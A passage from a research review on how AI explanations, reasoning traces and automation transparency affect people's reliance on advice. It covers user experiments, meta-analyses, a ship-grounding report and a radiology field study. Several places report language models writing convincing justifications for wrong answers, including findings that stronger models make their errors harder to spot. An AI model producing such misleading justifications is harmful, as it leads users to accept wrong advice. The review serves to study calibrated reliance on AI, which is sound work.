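The apartment experiments are the only ones in the table that tested comprehension and also recorded how people handled wrong advice. However, they compared groups, so they don't show whether the people who understood the formula best were the ones who failed to correct the price. Comparing each person's guesses about the model with their final estimates would help answer this. If the people who guessed most accurately corrected the price least, knowing the formula may have drawn them towards the model's figure. If they corrected it most, the failures more likely came from people who were shown the formula but didn't take it in.

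## Experiments with explanations written by language models

A language model's explanation is easy to read but may not describe how the model reached its answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats such an explanation only as an argument that the answer is correct.

Many recent models write out a long series of steps before they answer, which researchers call a reasoning trace or chain of thought. Mainstream products often hide these steps from users, according to *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show summaries instead. A summary can leave out false starts and doubts that might have warned the reader. Models can also write a justification for an existing answer, even a wrong one, and one model can justify another's answer without knowing how the other reached it.

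A language model's explanations can still contain real information about the model. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other AI models predicted a model's behavior correctly 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points more often when they could read its explanations. People seem to gain less. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. With explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, a gain of about 15 correct predictions in 700 that could easily be chance.

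### Five ways to present an answer

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether different kinds of text help people judge an answer they can't easily check. They used physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants were high-school graduates, who knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each person judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

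There were five groups of 25 people:

- The first saw only the problem and the answer.
- The second also saw R1's full reasoning trace.
- The third saw a summary of the trace, which GPT-4o-mini had written.
- The fourth saw a one-sided explanation, in which another model, DeepSeek V3, argued that the answer was correct.
- The fifth saw a two-sided explanation, in which V3 gave reasons why the answer might be correct and reasons why it might not.

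The case against an answer could be quite generic. For one integral that R1 had solved correctly, V3's argument against the answer was that a sign error in one step would lead to option B instead. This gave the reader something to check but was not evidence that R1 had made a mistake.

The main measure was false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong:

false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted.

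| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% | 43.6% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

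The paper's main text has slightly different accuracy figures, with traces and two-sided explanations tied at 60.4%. Those figures give another way to work out how often people accepted wrong answers. H and F are again the shares of right and wrong answers accepted, and A is the share of correct judgements. Half the answers were right, so A = (H + 1 − F)/2, and therefore

F = 1 + H − 2A.

For traces, this gives 1 + 0.760 − 2 × 0.604, or about 55%. The other results are 53% for the answer alone, 52% for summaries, 58% for one-sided explanations and 47% for two-sided ones. They are within about a percentage point of those in the table.

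### Were the explanations only persuasive?

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", because they lead people to accept more answers, whether right or wrong. They also conclude that only two-sided explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

Their tables don't support this conclusion. They write that traces and one-sided explanations increased false trust compared with the answer alone, but false trust was highest with the answer alone. They acknowledge this in a footnote and attribute it to the participants' limited knowledge. Traces led people to accept about 15 percentage points more of the right answers and no more of the wrong ones, so they did help people decide which answers to accept. The results for one-sided explanations fit the conclusion better, since people who saw them accepted more wrong answers,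 but the increase was only about 4 points, compared with 14 for right answers.

Summaries also helped. People who saw them accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw the answer alone. The ability to tell right advice from wrong, measured by d′, was about 0.57 with traces, 0.54 with two-sided explanations and 0.16 with the answer alone. The main difference between traces and two-sided explanations was that people who saw traces were more willing to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong.

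Whether that readiness to accept answers is a fault depends on how often the model is right. If it were right 90% of the time and people accepted right and wrong answers at the rates seen in the experiment, people with traces would judge about 72% of its answers correctly, and people with two-sided explanations about 66%. Two-sided explanations would still be better if accepting a wrong answer did more than about nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

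The statistical tests compared each group only with the two-sided group, so they do not settle most of these comparisons. People with two-sided explanations judged significantly more answers correctly than people with the answer alone (p = .032), and accepted significantly fewer wrong answers than people with one-sided explanations (p = .017). The two-sided group did not differ significantly from people with traces or summaries on either measure. The claim about persuasion depends on comparing traces and one-sided explanations with the answer alone, and neither comparison was tested.

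A rough calculation from the percentages in that comparison gives a 95% range for the effect of traces on acceptance of wrong answers, from a fall of 14 percentage points to a rise of 14. For right answers, the range is a rise of 2 to 28 points. These ranges are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats each person's judgements as independent. An experiment would need more than 650 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a 4-point rise in acceptance of wrong answers, like the one with one-sided explanations.

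The study gives fairly good evidence that a two-sided explanation is safer than a one-sided one when readers can't check the answer, and some evidence that it is better than no explanation. It doesn't show that reasoning traces mislead people.

### Which explanations people found helpful

Participants also said that the explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer for 83.0% of one-sided explanations, 72.4% of two-sided ones, 64.0% of summaries and 56.5% of traces. Both traces and summaries scored significantly lower than two-sided explanations. People found the trace least helpful, although it was the only text that R1 had written while working on the problem. They found V3's arguments more helpful, even though V3 had not produced the answer it was defending.

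Traces that people called unhelpful may still have helped them judge the answer. When people called a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time and judged it correctly 55.8% of the time. When they called it unhelpful, they accepted the answer 35.6% of the time and judged it correctly 66.7% of the time. A muddled trace may be a sign that the model had difficulty with the question, which a tidy summary would hide. But people rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have called it unhelpful because they had already decided the answer was wrong.

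The results also varied with what people already knew. Those who said they immediately knew the answer judged 80.0% of answers correctly with no explanation but only 61.5% with a two-sided one. Perhaps the list of possible mistakes made them doubt something they had right. Those who said they couldn't solve the problem did better with traces (58.9%) or two-sided explanations (56.7%) than with the answer alone (46.7%). The groups made about 200 judgements each, so these subsets are small and the differences are only suggestive.

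### Sources and contradictions

Kim and colleagues ran a larger, preregistered experiment with 308 people. Participants answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictional language model that was wrong half the time. Its answers came with an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither. The last column of the table is the average for right and wrong answers.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct decisions |
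|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

When nothing was added, people accepted more wrong answers than right ones. The researchers deliberately picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the wrong answers often sounded more plausible.

Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. This is better evidence of overreliance than Palod and colleagues had, but the false trust formula would not detect it. False trust is the share of accepted answers that were wrong, and it falls from about 54% without an explanation to 51% with one because acceptance of right answers rose even more. It also depends on how often the aid is right, so comparing it between studies can be misleading.

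Sources were more useful than explanations because they led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. They gave people a way to check the answer outside the model's text, though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. The links in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Links to invented or irrelevant pages might not help.

Some explanations contained evidence against their own answers. In one, the model answered that skin contains a higher percentage of water than lungs, then gave figures of 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contained a contradiction like this, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. The contradictions occurred naturally in three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers, so the two rates also come from different questions.

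### Confident wording and missing steps

The wording of an explanation can help people judge an answer if it reflects how likely the answer is to be right. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence and with its accuracy. People generally overestimated the accuracy (UC Irvine, 2025). The researchers then chose the wording of each explanation to match the model's confidence in that answer. People's confidence moved closer to the accuracy of all three models tested, and people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Matching the wording to the model's confidence only works if that confidence is a reasonable guide to the model's accuracy.

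Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, studied wording that carried no such information. They showed each of 800 people one AI judgement about whether the behaviour in a picture and a short text was morally acceptable. The AI's reasoning was either sound or contained one of three planted errors, and the researchers randomly gave it a hedged, neutral or confident tone. People said the reasoning contained an error in 50.4% of cases with a hedged tone, 47.0% with a neutral one and 40.5% with a confident one. These percentages seem to include cases where the reasoning was sound, so part of the fall may be because fewer people reported errors that weren't there. Tone made no significant difference to people's trust or their agreement with the judgement.

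The type of error made a bigger difference than tone.

| Reasoning | People who reported an error | Average trust, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

A missing step is harder for readers to find than a contradiction or an invented detail, because nothing in the text marks where it should be. Park and colleagues also examined reasoning from six models and found that missing steps were the most common error. Missing steps are a particular worry in summaries, because a reader can't tell whether the model skipped a step or the summary left it out. However, not every omission is a fault, and some participants may have thought the missing step too obvious to mention.

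Trust and agreement were correlated (r = 0.82). People who missed a planted error trusted the model about as much as people who saw sound reasoning (3.12 and 3.23), while those who noticed the error gave an average trust rating of 1.99. The experiment can't establish that people stop checking once they agree, because people who already disagreed may have looked harder for errors. Everyone also answered the question about errors first, so reporting one may have lowered the ratings that followed.

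### When readers can check the reasoning

Some later experiments used newer models but also changed the task, so they aren't direct replications of Palod and colleagues' study. The most favourable result comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used questions from a law school admission test. People were right 48.5% of the time when they saw only the model's prediction, 55.5% when they saw the prediction with an expert's explanation, and 72.5% when they saw it with an explanation written by a language model. The model alone was right 60% of the time. With its explanations, people accepted more of its right predictions and corrected more of its mistakes.

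Bansal and colleagues found no such benefit with law school questions, perhaps because their arguments supported every option, right or wrong. A law school question contains everything a reader needs to check an argument, whereas few of Palod and colleagues' participants could check a step in an integral. Judging by the reported statistics, only about 80 people took part in the newer experiment, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

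Explanations add less when people can already judge the answer. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, asked 19 students who had passed a mathematics test to judge answers to competition problems. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's reasoning. Each student judged eight answers in each condition, so the difference is only about four judgements.

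The same researchers report that more accurate models tend to write justifications that make their wrong answers harder to spot. The judges in this part of the study were AI models, whose verdicts agreed only moderately with the students' (κ of about 0.5). If people respond as these judges did, progress in AI could reduce the number of mistakes but make the remaining ones more dangerous.

Readers may also have information that the model lacks. In Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, 752 people predicted hiring decisions with advice from Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the second half, they also saw a rating of how well each candidate's personality fitted the job, and the researchers told them that the AI didn't have this rating. They agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time when its reasoning was hidden, 81.3% when they saw a brief version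 and 81.7% when they saw a long one.

This seems to conflict with the first convoy experiment, but there operators could check the hazards named in RoboLeader's reasons against the commander's messages. An argument about a candidate's education and experience can be sound and still leave out personality. The reader has to remember what is missing, as with the omitted steps in Park and colleagues' study.

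The gain in accuracy was also only modestly smaller when people saw the reasoning. The personality rating raised accuracy by 18.2 points when the reasoning was hidden, 16.2 with the brief version and 15.0 with the long one. Part of the difference may be because people who saw the reasoning did slightly better in the first half, when following the AI was usually a good policy, so the smaller gain doesn't by itself show that they ended up less accurate.

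### Formats that people prefer

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Graphionale*, tested whether a diagram of the argument would make a model's reasoning easier to check. They gave 204 people explanations by GPT-5.4, either as organised text or as a graph with the same content. On hard verbal puzzles, people given the graph followed wrong reasoning about 20 percentage points less often than people given the text, but found their explanations more demanding and less satisfying. On visual puzzles, people given the graph found it more satisfying than people given the text found theirs, but the share of explanations they correctly accepted or rejected was 16.5 percentage points lower.

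The graph probably helped with verbal puzzles because each box contained one step that people could check. In the visual puzzles, people had to translate the boxes back into shapes and positions, and some asked for highlighting on the picture itself. For both kinds of puzzle, a designer who chose the format users preferred would have chosen the worse one.

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) found a similar mismatch with GPT-5. Fifty people compared six formats for presenting the model's reasoning, and some examples contained a planted error. The most popular format, preferred overall by 26% of people, set out a plan before carrying it out. People located the error in only 57.1% of flawed examples in this format, compared with 95.5% for ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

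The researchers also warn that popular formats caused more false alarms. The rate was 20.8% for a format that split the problem into smaller ones and 7.7% for ordinary steps. The evidence for this is much weaker, because each person judged each format only once for errors, and the percentages correspond to about five false alarms in 24 judgements and two in 26. The difference in locating errors is too large to dismiss in the same way, although the planted errors may simply have been easier to see in some formats.

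## Reviews and meta-analyses

Many of the experiments described so far had 20 or 25 people in each group, too few to detect a modest effect reliably. If a better display raised operators' scores by 0.4 standard deviations, and each study tested it on two groups of 30, only about one study in three would find a statistically significant improvement. A reader who counted the results would see about twice as many failures as successes, even though the display helps.

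A meta-analysis avoids this problem by averaging effect sizes, with more weight given to more precise studies. Most of the meta-analyses below use the standardised mean difference (d), the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a d of 0.4 is a gain of 4 percentage points.

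### Reviews that count results

Bhaskara compared the five early studies of operator displays on each outcome. Showing operators the agent's reasons generally improved their performance, didn't change their workload ratings and rarely changed their response times. But the display with the most information was not always the best. In one route-planning task, operators who saw predictions as well as reasons used more fuel than those who saw only the reasons. In Mercado's experiment, the main exception, operators correctly rejected 67% of the planner's wrong recommendations when they saw its reasons, and 81% when they also saw its uncertainty.

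Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, searched two decades of publications and found 17 suitable experiments, the earliest from 2014. They concluded that transparency shows promise for improving situation awareness and performance without adding workload, both when people respond to an agent's proposals and when they supervise it. They found no clear pattern for people who only monitored an agent.

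Six of the 17 experiments involved proposals, so they are the closest to decision aids. Three found that transparency led people to accept more good proposals and reject more bad ones, and one found no such effect. None found a change in workload. Response times rose in one study, fell in two and stayed the same in another. Only one of the six measured situation awareness, which improved on the SAGAT test but not on the SART self-rating. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that SART may measure people's confidence in their awareness more than the awareness itself.

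They also report that no study found a fall in decision accuracy. This is only partly reassuring because they left out technical reports, and the six proposal studies don't include the convoy experiments, in which operators accepted more wrong suggestions when the display added the report's age.

Twelve of the 17 experiments used people with no expertise in the task, and sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176. Some studies reported full statistics and others almost none, so van de Merwe and colleagues could not calculate an average effect. They based their conclusions on counting results, which gives a study of 10 people much the same weight as a study of 176.

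### Two meta-analyses that disagree

*Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023) calculated average effects and found large benefits. *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026), a thesis that Wickens co-advised, gives the meta-analysis's effect sizes for introducing transparency or increasing its level.

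| Outcome | Overall | Routine tasks | When the automation fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.81 | 0.72 | 1.12 |
| Dependence on the automation | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.92 |
| Error rate | −0.99 | −1.02 | −0.44 |

An effect of −0.99 on errors is very large. If operators normally made errors in 20% of cases, with a standard deviation of 10 points, transparency would cut their error rate to about 10%.

In the last column, transparency increased people's dependence on automation most when the automation failed, which is when they should depend on it less. That should have led to more errors, yet errors fell. The two averages may come from different sets of studies, or some studies may have measured dependence in general and not at the moment of failure. Either way, the rise in trust and dependence during failures is not clearly beneficial, even though the error rate improved.

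Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* pooled ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making* (Rajabiyazdi, 2023), a talk about the same doctoral research, describes the method and goes further, finding "little evidence that automation transparency is a generalizable principle".

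The two analyses included different studies. Sargent and colleagues' analysis included 81, by Rajabiyazdi's count. Rajabiyazdi included only randomised controlled trials in which people faced uncertainty and had something to lose, and which made one of several prespecified comparisons. That left 46 experiments, 30 of which measured task performance. The ten studies in the pooled comparison tested the effect of adding a single type of information to a display.

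The same data can show a clear benefit from added information or almost none, depending on which displays are compared. In the first convoy experiment, operators accepted an average of 3.25 wrong suggestions when given no reason, 1.14 when given a reason, and 2.65 when given a reason and the report's age. Comparing each fuller display with the plain one gives reductions of 2.11 and 0.60, an average of 1.36. Comparing each display with the previous one, so that only one type of information is added at a time, gives a reduction of 2.11 and then an increase of 1.51, an average reduction of 0.30. Rajabiyazdi reports that Sargent and colleagues did not specify the basis of their comparisons.

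They also covered different outcomes. Rajabiyazdi's result is only about task performance, so it doesn't conflict with Sargent and colleagues' figures for trust and dependence. The disagreement is over performance, where Sargent and colleagues found an effect on errors but Rajabiyazdi did not find a reliable improvement.

The statistical model also affects the conclusion. Rajabiyazdi used a random-effects model, which assumes that the true effect differs from study to study and estimates the average. That estimate is very uncertain when there are few studies and their effects differ widely. Suppose the average benefit is 0.4, the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.6, and each study has two groups of 30. With ten studies, the 95% interval would run from about −0.1 to 0.9, so an analyst could not rule out zero. With 81 studies, it would run from about 0.3 to 0.5, and an analyst could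 conclude that there is a benefit on average.

In this example, transparency would still make performance worse in about a quarter of settings no matter how many studies the analyst added, because more studies improve the estimate of the average without making the displays more alike. The range of likely effects is more useful than the average to someone about to install a new display, so Rajabiyazdi also calculated a prediction interval, which estimates where the effect in a new setting would probably fall.

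Both results could be right if transparency helps on average but not reliably. Rajabiyazdi had not yet assessed the quality of the ten studies or checked for publication bias, the tendency for studies with striking results to be published more often. Ten studies that fail to show a benefit are also weak evidence that there is none. The evidence justifies trying a more transparent display, but not installing one without testing it first.

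### Explanations of AI advice

Haag's meta-analysis of 33 studies from 27 articles provides the best estimate of how explanations of AI predictions affect decisions on average. All the studies involved classification, such as deciding whether a review is genuine, and measured performance as the share of correct decisions.

People given AI advice with explanations did considerably better than people with no aid, with a standardized effect of 0.52 (95% interval 0.28 to 0.76, about 4,589 participants). That difference includes the benefit of the advice itself. Compared with unexplained advice, explained advice had an effect of only 0.09 (interval 0.01 to 0.16, 7,706 participants). If accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points, the explanation adds just under 1 point.

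People who cite the research can easily miss this distinction. Short cites a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues as evidence that explanations improve performance. But according to Haag, that meta-analysis estimated that adding explanations to AI advice had a similarly small effect, which was not statistically significant.

The results also varied between studies. I², the percentage of this variation beyond what chance would produce, was 86% in the comparison with no aid and 50% in the comparison with unexplained advice. Removing the five most extreme results from the second comparison lowered I² to 15% and barely changed the effect.

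Haag also rated each study's risk of bias, which is the chance that flaws in how researchers ran or reported it distorted the result. Common problems were missing details about how researchers assigned people to groups, and the removal of participants afterwards. Seventeen studies had a low risk, 12 raised some concerns and four had a high risk.

| Explained against unexplained advice | Effect (d) | 95% interval |
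|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Without the five most extreme results | 0.10 | 0.04 to 0.16 |
| Low risk of bias only | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| High risk of bias only | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| Without the high-risk studies | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 |

Studies that raised some concerns fell in between, with an effect of 0.11. The benefit shrinks as the studies get better, and in the best ones it is not clearly different from zero. The high-risk group contains few studies, so its estimate could easily be inaccurate. The pattern did not appear in the comparison with no aid, where low-risk studies found a larger effect (0.62) than those with some concerns (0.37). Still, these figures provide little support for the idea that explanations make a large difference to accuracy.

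Haag's estimates for some types of explanation are also very uncertain. Counterfactuals had an effect of −0.02, but the interval runs from −0.26 to 0.21, so they could do moderate harm or moderate good. Lists of important factors had an effect of 0.11, with a much narrower interval of 0.02 to 0.19.

As with Bansal and colleagues' beer reviews, an average accuracy score can also hide a rise in overreliance.

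Haag found an effect of 0.09 and Sargent and colleagues found one of 0.99, probably in part because of differences in what counts as transparency. According to Short, forms of transparency include an aid's confidence rating and the raw data behind its prediction. In Haag's analysis, some of the people with "unexplained" advice already saw the aid's confidence, so any benefit from that information was part of the baseline. Raw data can also help an operator do the task without the aid, which an explanation of the aid's reasoning may not do.

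### Average trust and calibrated trust

In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust, with a 95% interval from 0.174 to 0.218. They call this moderate in their abstract, but it is weak by the thresholds they give later, where moderate correlations start at 0.3. The correlation means that explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust, and it corresponds to a d of about 0.4, half the effect Sargent and colleagues found for operator displays.

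The narrow interval describes only the average correlation, and the correlation varied between studies (I² = 78%). A rough calculation from the spread Atf and Lewis report suggests that the true correlation in a new study could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.37.

It is also unclear what some of these correlations measure. Atf and Lewis looked for studies that reported statistics such as composite reliability, which researchers calculate for questionnaires. In some studies, "explainability" may therefore be users' rating of how explainable the system was, not whether it gave them an explanation. People who like a system may rate it highly on both explainability and trust. Thirty of the 90 studies measured trust with methods such as interviews or observation, and Atf and Lewis don't describe how they turned the results into correlations.

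Rosenbacke and colleagues (2024) reviewed research with clinicians in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI Applications in Health Care*. They found that explanations raised trust in some studies and lowered it in others, so an average across studies could hide opposite effects. Either change could be an improvement, depending on how trustworthy the program was.

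Even a strong correlation with average trust couldn't show whether people trust the right systems. Suppose half the participants use an aid that is right 90% of the time, and half use one that is right 50% of the time. Without explanations, both groups rate their trust at 4 out of 7. The table shows two possible results of adding explanations.

| | Trust in the good aid | Trust in the poor aid | Average trust |
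|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Explanation, first possibility | 5.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Explanation, second possibility | 3.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 |

In the first case, explanations help people distinguish the good aid from the poor one, while in the second, people end up trusting the wrong one. If individual ratings vary equally in all the groups, the correlation between explanation and trust is the same in both cases, so a meta-analyst who had only that correlation could not tell them apart.

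To find out whether trust is calibrated, researchers have to vary both the aid's reliability and how much the display shows, and check whether trust follows reliability more closely when people see more. Short describes four published experiments that did this, with conflicting results. Two found that transparency made no difference to how strongly reliability affected trust. In a third, which simulated coffee manufacturing, transparency made trust more sensitive to reliability. In the fourth, by Gegoff and colleagues (2024), transparency reduced how much trust fell when the advice was less reliable.

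In the fourth result, the more transparent display also made people more accurate, even though the result sounds like worse calibration. When reliability was low, they rejected good advice less often. Perhaps people with the sparser display had become too suspicious. Researchers could not have worked this out from trust ratings alone. Four experiments that differ this much are too few for a useful average.

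### The missing measure of comprehension

None of these four meta-analyses pooled scores from tests of whether people understood the aid. Atf and Lewis pooled results on trust, Haag pooled results on decision accuracy, and Rajabiyazdi compared task performance. Sargent and colleagues analysed performance, workload, trust and situation awareness, according to Rajabiyazdi.

Situation awareness is the closest of these, but tests of it rarely cover the aid itself, and studies measure it less often than trust. Of the 46 experiments Rajabiyazdi reviewed, 38 measured trust and 12 measured situation awareness. The older reviews show the same gap. Only one of the five studies Bhaskara reviewed tested situation awareness, and none tested whether operators had an accurate mental model of the agent.

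*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate association between situation awareness and task performance. Even a correlation of 0.5 would leave three-quarters of the variation in performance unexplained, so researchers can't infer understanding from good performance.

Explanations add little to accuracy on average (0.09 in Haag), and without pooled comprehension scores, nobody can say why. People may not understand the explanations, in which case designers should make them clearer or train people to read them. Or people may understand them but still be unable to tell when the aid is wrong. Clearer explanations won't help then, and the display needs different information, such as a warning about an unusual case.

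Haag excluded 15 articles because their participants had to predict what a model would do, which is one way to test comprehension. Pooling their results would show whether explanations help people predict a model's output, but not whether those people make better decisions. To test that, researchers need experiments that measure both prediction and decision quality in the same people, as the apartment-price experiments did.

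## Accident reports, interviews and records of use

Unlike participants in simulator experiments, ship's officers and radiologists may use the same equipment for years, are responsible for the outcome, and work within the time their employers allow. Studying them can reveal habits that don't have time to form in a short experiment. But nobody assigns them to displays at random, so a department that ignores its aid may differ from one that follows it in workload, training and case difficulty, as well as in what its display shows.

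### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

On the evening of 10 June 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board, ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island. No one was injured, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The ship was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), traces the error to a loose cable.

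The cable connecting the ship's GPS receiver to its antenna came loose about an hour after the ship left port. The receiver switched automatically to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the last known one using the ship's speed and compass heading. Dead reckoning ignores wind and current, which pushed the ship 17 miles off its route over the next 33 hours. The autopilot steered the ship by itself, so it was not strictly a decision aid, but the officers had to decide from its display whether to intervene.

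The receiver signalled the change with a series of chirps, like a wristwatch alarm, that lasted one second. From then on its screen showed the letters SOL, meaning it had no valid satellite position, and DR, for dead reckoning. But the letters were much smaller than the normal status information, and the estimated coordinates looked exactly like satellite ones. The receiver was also in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch usually sat. It had a switch for a louder external alarm, but the installer hadn't connected one.

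The console gave no sign of the problem. The receiver marked its data as invalid, but the manufacturer hadn't programmed the autopilot to read that marking, because the designers expected a GPS receiver without a satellite signal to send blank positions. The map on the console therefore kept showing the ship on its planned route.

The autopilot had an alarm for bad position data. It estimated the ship's position by dead reckoning and sounded the alarm if this differed from the receiver's position by more than 200 metres. Once the receiver was also using dead reckoning, with the same compass and speed readings, both estimates were wrong by the same amount. The difference between them stayed close to zero even when the ship's accumulated drift reached 17 miles.

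A comparison with Loran-C, the ship's separate radio navigation system, would have exposed the error. The two systems normally agreed to within about a mile even near Bermuda, and the ship would have drifted a mile in two hours at half a knot.

### What the officers noticed and believed

All the watch officers testified that they hadn't seen SOL or DR before the grounding, although they had seen the letters on other occasions and knew what they meant. They plotted the ship's position every hour from coordinates on the same small screen, so they probably looked at it more than 30 times. The NTSB concludes that they read the coordinates without attending to the letters.

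Earlier faults had taught the officers to rely on the map on the console and the position alarm to notice GPS trouble. When something blocked or disturbed the satellite signal, generally for a few minutes, the receiver showed SOL and DR, the map jumped about and the alarm usually sounded. The jumping map and the alarm were much harder to miss than the letters. On this voyage the map was steady and the alarm silent, so the officers probably saw no reason to doubt the GPS.

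The officers also had reason to trust the GPS, which had been reliable for more than three years. The captain required them to plot positions by hand, apparently as a check. But they took the coordinates from the GPS, so the chart was bound to agree with the map.

On the last evening, several signs contradicted the map.

| Time | Sign | What the officer on watch did |
|---|---|---|
| 18:45 | Radar showed an object where the first buoy of the Boston traffic lanes should have been | Took it for the buoy, though glare later hid it from view; it was probably a different buoy, about 15 miles from the right one |
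| From 20:30 | Lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights | Acknowledged the reports but took no action; the red lights were on Nantucket |
| By 21:45 | The second buoy had not appeared | Told the master that it had |
| After 22:10 | A lookout reported blue and white water ahead | Acknowledged the report but took no action |

The ship ran aground at 22:25. The officer who had made up the sighting of the second buoy explained that the GPS showed the ship on track and that the radar had perhaps failed to pick up the buoy.

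### Transparency, comprehension or trust?

The first failure was a lack of transparency. Small letters in another room indicated the change, but someone sitting at the console was unlikely to see them, and the console itself did not show the change. The NTSB believes that an external alarm, if connected, would have alerted the officers soon after they left Bermuda.

Comprehension also failed, because the officers could explain the letters but probably didn't know that the alarm couldn't detect this fault. The NTSB is not entirely consistent, because it also cites their lack of knowledge about the receiver's dead-reckoning (DR) mode as evidence of poor training. Perhaps they knew what DR stood for but hadn't worked out what it meant for the autopilot. A quiz on the symbols would not have revealed this, and the cruise line gave no exam on the system. The officer on watch at the grounding had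 joined the ship less than six weeks earlier and had trained on the job for three weeks.

The error then persisted because the officers trusted the GPS. Their trust was justified by its general record but not by its condition on that voyage, and they interpreted what they saw outside to fit the map. Better disclosure would probably have prevented the accident, but the poor disclosure doesn't excuse the response to the lookouts. Reports of unexpected red lights were a reason to check the ship's position, whatever the display showed.

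The NTSB lists the officers' overreliance first in its statement of probable cause, then the cruise line's training, the design of the system and its procedures, and the inaction of the officer on watch. Correcting any one of these might have prevented the grounding. A depth alarm might also have prevented it, but someone had left the alarm at its harbour setting of zero. At the usual setting of 3 metres, it could have sounded as much as 40 minutes before the ship grounded.

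A single accident with so many causes can't show how much the display contributed. To estimate that, investigators would need to know how often crews on similar ships had the same fault and noticed the letters in time, but accident reports don't cover those voyages.

### Radiologists and unexplained results

In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) studied 40 radiologists whose AI tools gave no reasons for their results. They observed three departments of a large US teaching hospital for more than 500 hours over ten months, documented more than 1,000 diagnoses made with and without AI, and conducted 33 interviews. When radiologists used AI, they formed their own opinion before opening the tool's result. In most of the cases observed, the result differed from their opinion.

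Published studies had found that all three tools performed about as well as radiologists or usually agreed with them, but the radiologists could only guess how a tool had reached a particular result. Those who assessed bone age, the maturity of a child's skeleton, had the most elaborate guesses. One suspected that the tool used more of the hand than people do. Another worried that it might rely on the wrist bones, but a colleague questioned whether it used the wrist at all. The department's radiologists were also baffled by results such as "11 years 8 months", because they judged bone age by matching an X-ray to standard images a year apart. Software that could highlight the relevant parts of the X-ray existed, but the hospital's version didn't include it.

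| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the tool showed | Circles on a CT scan | Shapes on a mammogram | An age, and whether it was normal |
| What radiologists could check it against | Thin slices of the scan, with adjustable contrast, and earlier scans | Several views of the breast, earlier images and medical records | One X-ray and a textbook of standard images |
| How sure they were without the tool | Often unsure | Often unsure | Fairly sure |
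| What they did with its results | Regularly used them | Mostly dismissed them | Rarely changed their minds |

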